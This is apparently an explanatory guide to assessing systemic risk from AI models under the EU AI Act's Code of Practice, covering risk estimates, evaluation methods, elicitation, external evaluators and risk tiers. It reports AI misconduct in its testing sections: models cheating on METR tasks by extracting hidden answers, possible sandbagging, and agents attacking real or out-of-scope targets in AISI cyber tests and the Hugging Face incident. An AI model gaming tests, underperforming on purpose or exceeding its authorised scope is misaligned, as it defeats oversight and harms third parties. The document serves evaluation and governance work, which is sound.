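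Another reason for caution is that human experts, nine in total, estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the rest, the researchers had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where both made estimates, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model's figures implied, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The model's probabilities were close to the humans', but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

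They still think numerical estimates are worth publishing. When experts put numbers on each step, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about the difficulty of breaking in. Numbers also make it easier to find out that a forecast was wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its developers have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is consistent with almost any outcome. The SaferAI methodology also points to aviation, where the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, a limit that nobody could enforce without estimating a probability.

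### The objection of false precision

A figure such as €50 million can be the product of several guesses and still look like a measurement. A company's board might compare it with a figure of €40 million for another model and treat the difference as real, although both figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Poor data may not be the only problem. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI involves "radical uncertainty", in which people can't conceive of all the relevant events. On this view, nobody can assign sensible probabilities to outcomes that nobody can list, although the paper acknowledges that some theorists don't share the formal account of probability behind the argument. The objection is stronger for loss of control, which has no past catastrophes to count and no baseline without AI to compare with, than for ransomware, which has a long record of attacks and losses.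 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that insurance methods work well for harms that have a price but can miss those that arise when several risks interact. It lists quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open area of research.

The Code accepts qualitative scores, so it doesn't force anyone to invent numbers. But verbal scores can hide changes in risk. In the worked example, "unlikely" and "high impact" could describe the risk both before and after the model doubled it, so the matrix would show no change. Verbal scores also rest on assumptions about attackers and damage without stating them.

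A middle course is to use broad numerical bands. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues for bands that span orders of magnitude, which would suit inputs that are uncertain by a factor of ten. Recording the quality of the evidence also helps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats a subjective probability as a statement of what the assessor believes, given the available knowledge, and recommends telling decision-makers how strong that knowledge is. This advice also applies to systemic risk. A provider could report that its model adds €5 million to €500 million of expected harm a year, that the success rate comes from extensive testing, and that the attempt rate comes from three interviews. Whoever decides on the release would then know that the attempt rate is the less reliable figure, and that more interviews might narrow the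 range more than another month of tests.

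## Testing the model

In the power grid example, the estimate of harm depended most on the attackers' success rate with the model, and that figure has to come largely from tests. Article 55(1)(a) calls for standardised protocols, but neither the article nor the Code names one. Appendix 3 of the Code instead sets quality standards for scientific rigour, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, the testing of safeguards, and the staff and time available.

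A full assessment must include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model's behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. This is necessary because a fixed test can reveal only what its designers thought to look for. For example, a company that tests its model only on known hacking techniques won't find out that the model is also good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords.

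### What each method can show

Under Measure 3.2, the company can choose any testing methods that suit the model and the risk. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer set: questions with known answers | Whether the model has a body of knowledge, such as how to fix a failed virology experiment | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
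| Task-based evaluation: the model does a job, often with tools | Whether it can carry out the steps itself, such as breaking into a test server | How it would cope with conditions the task leaves out, such as defenders who respond |
| Benchmark: a standard set of questions or tasks with common scoring | How the model compares with other models | How much real-world harm a given score implies |
| Red-teaming and other adversarial testing: people or programs try to make the model misbehave | That a safeguard can fail, and how | That no other way around the safeguard exists |
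| Human uplift study: people attempt a task with and without the model | How much the model helps that kind of person | How much it would help more skilled people |
| Model organism: a model that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait | Whether the company's tests would detect the trait | Whether the company's own model has it |
| Simulation: an artificial setting, such as a simulated electorate | Effects that are too large or dangerous to try out | Anything the designers left out of the setting |
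| Proxy evaluation: a harmless task that stands in for a classified one | Whether the model has skills that the classified task requires | Whether it could do the classified task itself |

A company will usually need several methods to test for one risk. It might start with a cheap virology question set and pay for a human study only if the model does well.

Some risks have more ready-made tests than others. METR's template framework suggests ten evaluations for loss of control but only two for harmful manipulation, and it warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm. A company with a persuasive model may therefore have to design much of its own testing.

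### Validity and reproducibility

Under Appendix 3.1, every evaluation must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting where it was run. A chemistry exam of 20 questions that have circulated online for years would fail this standard. The model may have seen the answers in training, and even if it hasn't, a score of 10 out of 20 could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Using 500 unpublished questions removes the first problem, and a score of 250 narrows the range to about 46% to 54%. Evaluators can also demonstrate internal validity by repeating the test with different prompts, reading the model's transcripts, and not telling human graders which answers came from the model.

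External validity is whether a test result holds outside the test. A model that can break into an undefended server with outdated software may still be unable to break into a power company. The server test could be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to the real risk. A realistic copy of a power company's network, with staff who respond to alarms, would be a much better guide. The AI company should also document how the copy still differs from a real network.

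Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. If an expert gets a model to give dangerous advice, others can try to repeat the result only if she kept a record, such as her prompts, the settings and the exact model version. Publishing all this material could spoil the test, because future models might train on it, and some of it may itself be dangerous. A company can avoid both problems by releasing the material securely to the AI Office, which counts as evidence of reproducibility under the Code.

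### Three results for one model

METR (2026) ran into a validity problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks and recording how long humans take to do them. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

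- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

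None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A company applying the Code could face the same choice with much higher stakes. If one of its risk tiers began at 50 hours, the model's point estimate would fall below that threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two. The company should therefore choose its scoring rule before it sees the results, and report how much the other rules would change them. It should also fix the tasks the model exploited and rerun them. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions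 can affect how often a model cheats, so varying them would also be useful.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. The judgement is reasonable, but it relies on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

The cheating is itself a finding, because evaluations under Measure 3.2 cover a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour, including attempts to conceal it, because this suggests that the company would also notice worse tendencies. But METR would become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

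Even without cheating, the newest models are hard to measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. Lee also questions how well such tests reflect real work. Their tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while much real work depends on other people and on goals that change along the way.

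Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A company that measured only coding could therefore overestimate how close its model is to automating research. Harder tasks may not prevent this error for long, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's new results as evidence that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

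### Bringing out what the model can do

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full range of abilities and tendencies. Testers can give the model more computing time, better tools, better prompts or extra training on the kind of task being tested. They can also improve its scaffolding, the software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

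The number of attempts testers allow greatly affects how capable a model appears. A model that finds a working exploit in 10% of attempts looks weak if testers allow only one attempt. But an attacker who can run it ten times, and can tell when an exploit works, has a 65% chance of getting a working exploit, assuming the attempts are independent.

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. If one scenario involves a criminal group with experienced AI engineers, trying a few simple prompts isn't enough. Testers must also match the conditions in which people will use the model. These include any product the company is considering, and any use of similar models that the company knows about and can't rule out for its own. For example, if customers already connect a competitor's model to their email and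 payment systems, and the company can't rule out the same use of its own model, it can't test that model only in a bare chat window.

Under METR's template, testers should run an AI agent until its performance levels off or until it costs as much as a skilled human would charge for the same task. This rule works well for scenarios in which attackers want to save money, but it could be too lenient for a state-backed group that would pay more than the human rate for secrecy or speed.

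The company must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). To sandbag only during tests, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Testers can make the environment more realistic, read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and train it further on the task to see whether its score jumps. A large jump shows that the model can score higher than it originally did, but doesn't prove sandbagging, because the model may have learned something from the extra training.

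None of these checks is conclusive. A model could leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. That reasoning is also much weaker evidence of honesty if developers trained it directly to look acceptable, and the template asks them to disclose whether they did.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The CBRN scenarios concern whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they couldn't do before, and human uplift studies come closest to measuring this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without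 the companies' safety classifiers.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to succeed. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and an effect that would more than double the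 risk in a scenario where this step is the bottleneck.

Partial progress was more informative than final success. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it mastered cell culture about six days sooner. A company that runs its own trial should therefore record how far each person gets, especially if it expects few people to finish.

The trial's design was strong in some respects: the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. The results may understate what a more skilled user could achieve, so the researchers caution against treating them as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left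 out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

In the trial, models that outperform experts on biology benchmarks gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. For a provider assessing a new model, the result is useful mainly as a warning that benchmark scores can overstate how much practical help a model gives. It can't establish that a 2026 model is safe, because the newest model in the trial came out in August 2025. The results appeared six months after that release, so a company that wants a similar study of its own model will have to start long before release, perhaps with an earlier version.

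### Testing the safeguards

Tests of a model without its safeguards show what an attacker might gain by getting past them. The company must also test the safeguards, and Appendix 3.3 requires more thorough testing the more the company relies on them. If the company would accept a risk only because a filter blocks dangerous requests, it must test the filter thoroughly. A lighter check can be enough if the model lacks the dangerous ability.

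The company must consider whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled it, and how likely it is to become less effective. A filter that blocks 99% of last year's known attack prompts may do much worse against people who study its refusals and adapt, so testers have to adapt too. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing of the model and its safeguards. Automated tests can cover far more attempts, but experienced people are more likely to notice an approach that nobody programmed.

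How the company distributes the model also affects what it needs to test. If users can download the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and a filter on the company's own servers won't affect their copies. Testing only the hosted version would miss both risks.

### Staff, access and time

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Software engineers could run a nerve agent test but be unable to tell whether the model's answers would work. Samwald and colleagues list three indications of expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method for the risk, or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

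The team also needs suitable access to the model, which can include its chains of thought, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. A team that can use only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. Such access can put a model's security at risk, so the company must protect that access.

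Teams must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs that artificially lower scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most risks with most methods. This is a strong default, not an absolute minimum, so a company that allows only ten days should have a good reason.

For the model due for release on 28 June 2027, an evaluation lasting 20 working days would have to start by 31 May to finish on the last working day before release. In practice, that is too late, because the company would have no time to analyse the results, add a safeguard or test the model again. If training continued into June, the company would also be testing an unfinished model and would have to show that the results still applied to the final version. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which gave it about 20 working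 days for the entire evaluation. Most new models will also need outside evaluators, to whom the Code extends the same standards of access, information and time.

### When a model is similar to an assessed one

Full testing of every small variant would be wasteful, so Appendix 2 allows lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares the new model with a safe reference model, separately for each risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

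Consider a company that has fully assessed a large model and now trains a smaller, cheaper one on the large model's answers, for use in customer service. To treat the small model as similarly safe for cyber offence, it must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different scenario for a cyber attack.
- The small model scores no higher than the large one on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
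- The company knows of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

If the small model qualifies, the company doesn't have to let outside evaluators test it for cyber offence before release or give them free access to assess that risk afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it.

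The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, decide whether the risks are acceptable and justify the comparison in its Model Report. The August 2025 version of METR's template also allows lighter internal evaluations for such models. The Code doesn't expressly allow this, but a company doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so the practical difference may be small.

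A company can easily misapply the exemption if it looks only at size or general benchmark scores. If it lets anyone download the small model but keeps the large one on its own servers, attackers can strip the small model's safeguards, and its lower scores don't offset that risk. A small model with extra training in finding software flaws could also be better at hacking than the large one while scoring lower on every general test. The relevant benchmarks are those for the risk in question, and the company has to elicit both models' capabilities equally well.

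Small increases can also add up. If each of five successive models scores two points higher than the one before, every step may look minor, but the last model scores ten points above the original. Comparing each new model with the original reference would prevent this. Reference models released before the Code may also never have gone through a full assessment. The danger is limited because a new model has to score no higher than the old one, apart from minor gains, and few new flagship models will meet that condition.

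METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used similar reasoning but would not automatically satisfy the Code. METR considered the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, with no critical changes to its architecture, affordances or training incentives. METR assessed whether the model was still unlikely to pose certain dangers, whereas the Code's test is whether the risk has materially increased. METR's judgement also covered only automated AI research and models that replicate out of control, so it couldn't support an exemption for biological risk or manipulation.

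A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it skipped. If several small models rely on the same reference, they lose their exemption together, and the company may need to evaluate them all at once.

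## Bringing in independent evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a company to have a new model tested before release by independent external evaluators, whose conclusions it doesn't control, in addition to running its own tests, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give such evaluators free access to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the reasons for using outside testers. Another reason is that a company's own testers work for an employer that usually wants to release the model.

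### What the company owes evaluators

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence for the decision to release | Evidence on whether the risk is still acceptable |
| Cost | The Code doesn't settle who pays | Access is free |
| Chains of thought | As appropriate | Yes, if available |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | As appropriate | Yes |
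| Company's use of the test data | No storage or analysis without the evaluators' permission | Only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and no training without permission |
| Exceptions | Similarly safe model, or a failed search for an evaluator | Similarly safe model only |

Before release, the company and its evaluators can disagree about what access "as appropriate" requires. A team that studies political persuasion may have little use for the model's internal calculations, but one that tests for nerve agent knowledge clearly needs a version that doesn't refuse. The company must also protect the weights from insiders, so it may offer evaluators a terminal in its office instead of a copy of the model.

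After a model's release, the company must give evaluators access to the version on the market that is most capable in the area of the risk being assessed, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for assessing applications, and can set stricter ones for the more dangerous version. For example, it might let twenty university groups test the public version over the internet, but let only three vetted groups test the other, on the company's own hardware. The Code requires an "adequate" number of evaluators but gives no figure.

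To qualify for testing before release, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in model evaluation and proper information security. They must also agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it. The security requirement matters because a test can itself cause harm. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. GPT-5.6 Sol was running without its cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

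### When a company can't find an evaluator

The exception for companies that cannot find evaluators applies only if the company started looking early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Emailing a few evaluators the week before release would not qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the condition as evaluators who "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts", which leaves out the requirement to start early.

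A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, or longer if there are public holidays. For the model due for release on 28 June 2027, the company would have to open the call by 3 May, the day it notifies the Commission, and start testing by 31 May. That leaves no time to compare applications, sign contracts, set up secure access or act on the results. If the company allows two weeks for contracts and another two to act on the results, it has to open the call by 5 April.

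The public call is only an example, and a company that already has an agreement with a qualified evaluator doesn't need one.

A company that uses the failed-search exception must take the missing outside test into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it could gain from failing to find an evaluator. The company's own results may be correct, but nobody independent has checked whether its testers chose the right tasks or tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Suppose the next cyber tier begins at a score of 50, the model scores 42 in the company's own tests, and the company normally leaves a safety margin of 5 points. The model passes with that margin, but fails if the company doubles it because no outsider has checked the score. The company then needs better evidence or more safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how much to add to the margin.

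Small and mid-sized companies may ask the AI Office for help with both duties.

### Protection for evaluators

Measure 3.5 forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. For example, the company can't sue a university team over an embarrassing paper or close its account. The protection applies as long as the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it;
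- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they do come across such data, collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as legally feasible;
- do not deliberately use the model for anything that seriously endangers public safety and security;
- do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the value chain, although disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat;
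- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly.

Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A team that reports a flaw on 6 September 2027 can normally publish by 18 October. A longer delay has to be exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A prompt that unlocks weapons advice and that the company can't yet block would probably justify a longer delay, but a low safety score would not.

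The ban on training with test data also keeps the evaluators' tests usable for later models.

These protections have gaps. Appendix 3.5 doesn't repeat the ban on retaliation or the 30-day limit, so evaluators who test a model before release should have both written into their contracts. It is also unclear whether "legal or technical retaliation" covers not inviting a critic back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, as saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

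### Who counts as independent

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the company's control in reaching conclusions, and the means of ensuring this include contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. The definition gives no thresholds or examples, so most real cases require judgement.

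A paid contractor can still be independent. A security firm that earns 2% of its revenue from the company can afford to lose it as a client, but one that earns 60% probably can't. Accenture, which Anthropic has named as its first "embedded evaluator", is a harder case. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if it could argue that a firm of its size doesn't depend on Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic would need strong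 conflict-of-interest safeguards to argue that Accenture meets the Code's definition.

Free credits for using the model are less of a problem. Since Measure 3.5 obliges companies to provide free access, credits spent on testing can't disqualify an evaluator. But if a small non-profit ran all its other research on credits that the company could cancel at any time, it would depend on the company both financially and operationally.

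Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they may need their cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. A company that can withhold access has some leverage over an institute, but doesn't control its conclusions. A government may also want its AI industry to succeed, but the definition covers only dependence on the company. The first draft of the Code, as quoted by The Decoder, suggested the AI Office as one of the testers, but Appendix 3.5 of the final Code names no organisation.

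Embedded evaluators vary so much that the label is a poor guide to their independence. Anthropic's chief executive promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and OpenAI's quickly followed. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Under these terms, METR seems free to reach its own conclusions.

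SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It may still be independent, because the definition of independence concerns control over an evaluator's conclusions, not over publication. But if an evaluator has access under Measure 3.5, Anthropic couldn't withhold approval for more than 30 business days without an exceptional reason.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls far short of an employee's. They can't read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than outside scrutiny.

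Even an independent embedded evaluator may not satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires outsiders to evaluate the model itself for the risk in question. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, and Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. These reviews could expose serious weaknesses, but a company would still need an outside team to test its next model for biological risk.

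### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation with its cyber classifiers switched off. The model's task was to carry out a security test, and AISI measured how often it exceeded that task by completing a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did it.

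AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

This evaluation shows why evaluators need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. With the classifiers on, AISI might have learned mainly that they worked, and much less about what the model tends to do without them. The rate doesn't predict how often the public version would attack anyone, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. AISI also warns that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It could have been more reckless if it treated the targets as fake, or more careful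 if it identified the situation as a test.

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
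|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model needed well under half the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A company that used these results to estimate the risk to a power grid operator would still need to work out how alert defenders change the chance that an attack succeeds.

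AISI had planned to use the range for several months. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the models got through it the first time AISI tested them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. The findings came out about two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the Code, the company must receive the results of an outside test before release for them to count towards the decision.

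### Too few evaluators, too many secrets, too little time

The companies rely on a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that the field needs a viable business model, because nobody has settled who will pay for the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

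Krell is probably right about auditing a whole company, but the evaluations in Appendix 3.5 are narrower, and six specialists could test one model for one risk. A legal duty to hire evaluators could also create the steady demand that new groups need. Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed that governments require developers to engage independent evaluators.

The companies could also worsen the shortage. To prevent leaks, they have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If five developers needed a biology evaluator and only three groups qualified, this rule would leave two developers without an evaluator, and both might then claim the failed-search exception.

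Confidentiality is the hardest of these disputes, because the details a company most wants to keep secret can be the ones that reveal a risk. Reuters reports that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

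The investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, shows how a company can influence a report without a veto. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting the report, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. The Code's definition of independence doesn't clearly address this kind of pressure.

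Evaluators also depend on what staff tell them. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

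Short visits make missing information harder to notice. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so under the original plan they would have had to write their report from incomplete records. Transluce's first project at OpenAI lasts only six weeks, though the two organisations intend to follow it with a broader one of about eight weeks in early 2027.

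New models come out so quickly that companies will find it hard to search for new evaluators each time. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about eleven weeks later. In the June example, a public call, contracts, testing and a response to the results would take twelve weeks. Standing agreements would save time, but a small evaluator that gets most of its income from one would no longer be financially independent.

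## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Once a company has its test results and risk estimates, it must decide whether the risks are acceptable, and under Commitment 4 it may proceed only if they are. Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a numerical limit, such as a cap on the expected harm a model may add each year or on the share of hacking tasks it may solve. The company sets its own criteria and must justify them in its Framework.

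### Setting the tiers

For each of the four specified systemic risks, the company must define measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities. It may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities or the estimated risk. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. For instance, a company worried about companion chatbots might accept the risk only while surveys find serious dependence in fewer than one in 10,000 users.

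A tier such as "the model is dangerously good at hacking" isn't measurable, because two competent testers could disagree about whether a model has reached it. A tier such as "the model solves at least 50% of these 200 tasks, with these tools and this budget" leaves much less room for disagreement.

At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company still has a threshold for when to do more. The test must also include tasks the model can't yet solve, or the company can't use it to measure further progress.

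The company must then justify how its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. A good justification connects the tier to the harm. In the earlier power grid example, with ten attempts a year and €500 million of harm per success, each percentage point on the attackers' success rate adds €50 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the company will accept at most an extra €100 million a year without new safeguards. It should then set the tier at the test score that corresponds to a 3% success rate, compared with 1% without the model.

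That score is hard to find because test results don't correspond neatly to real attacks. The company also has to explain why it chose €100 million rather than €10 million, which is a value judgement that testing can't settle.

When a model reaches a tier, the company must apply the safeguards it has promised for that tier. The risk may still be acceptable once those safeguards are in place and work.

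### A safety margin in practice

When a company compares the score with the tier, it must include a safety margin for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas: the sources of the risk, the assessment itself and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give examples for each, such as a model that improves after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around.

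Suppose a company's cyber tier starts at 50% success on a task set, and its new model scores 38%. On the company's last three models, outside researchers later got scores 6, 8 and 10 points higher than its own testers had. The company therefore adds 10 points for under-elicitation and another 5 for later improvements, such as better software for running the model as an agent. The total is 53%, so the company has to treat the tier as reached and put the promised safeguards in place.

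The result is sensitive to how the company sets and combines the allowances:

| Approach | Score used for the decision | Tier reached? |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38% | No |
| Add both allowances (38 + 10 + 5) | 53% | Yes |
| Combine the allowances as independent random errors (38 + 11) | 49% | No |
| Test for longer, which raises the score to 41% but justifies a smaller elicitation allowance (41 + 3 + 5) | 49% | No |

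The third approach takes the square root of 10² + 5², which is about 11. That makes sense for errors that can go either way and partly cancel out. But under-elicitation and later improvements both mean the true figure is higher than the measured one, so adding the allowances is safer. The Code doesn't prescribe a method. Since the choice can decide the outcome, the company should make it before it sees the score.

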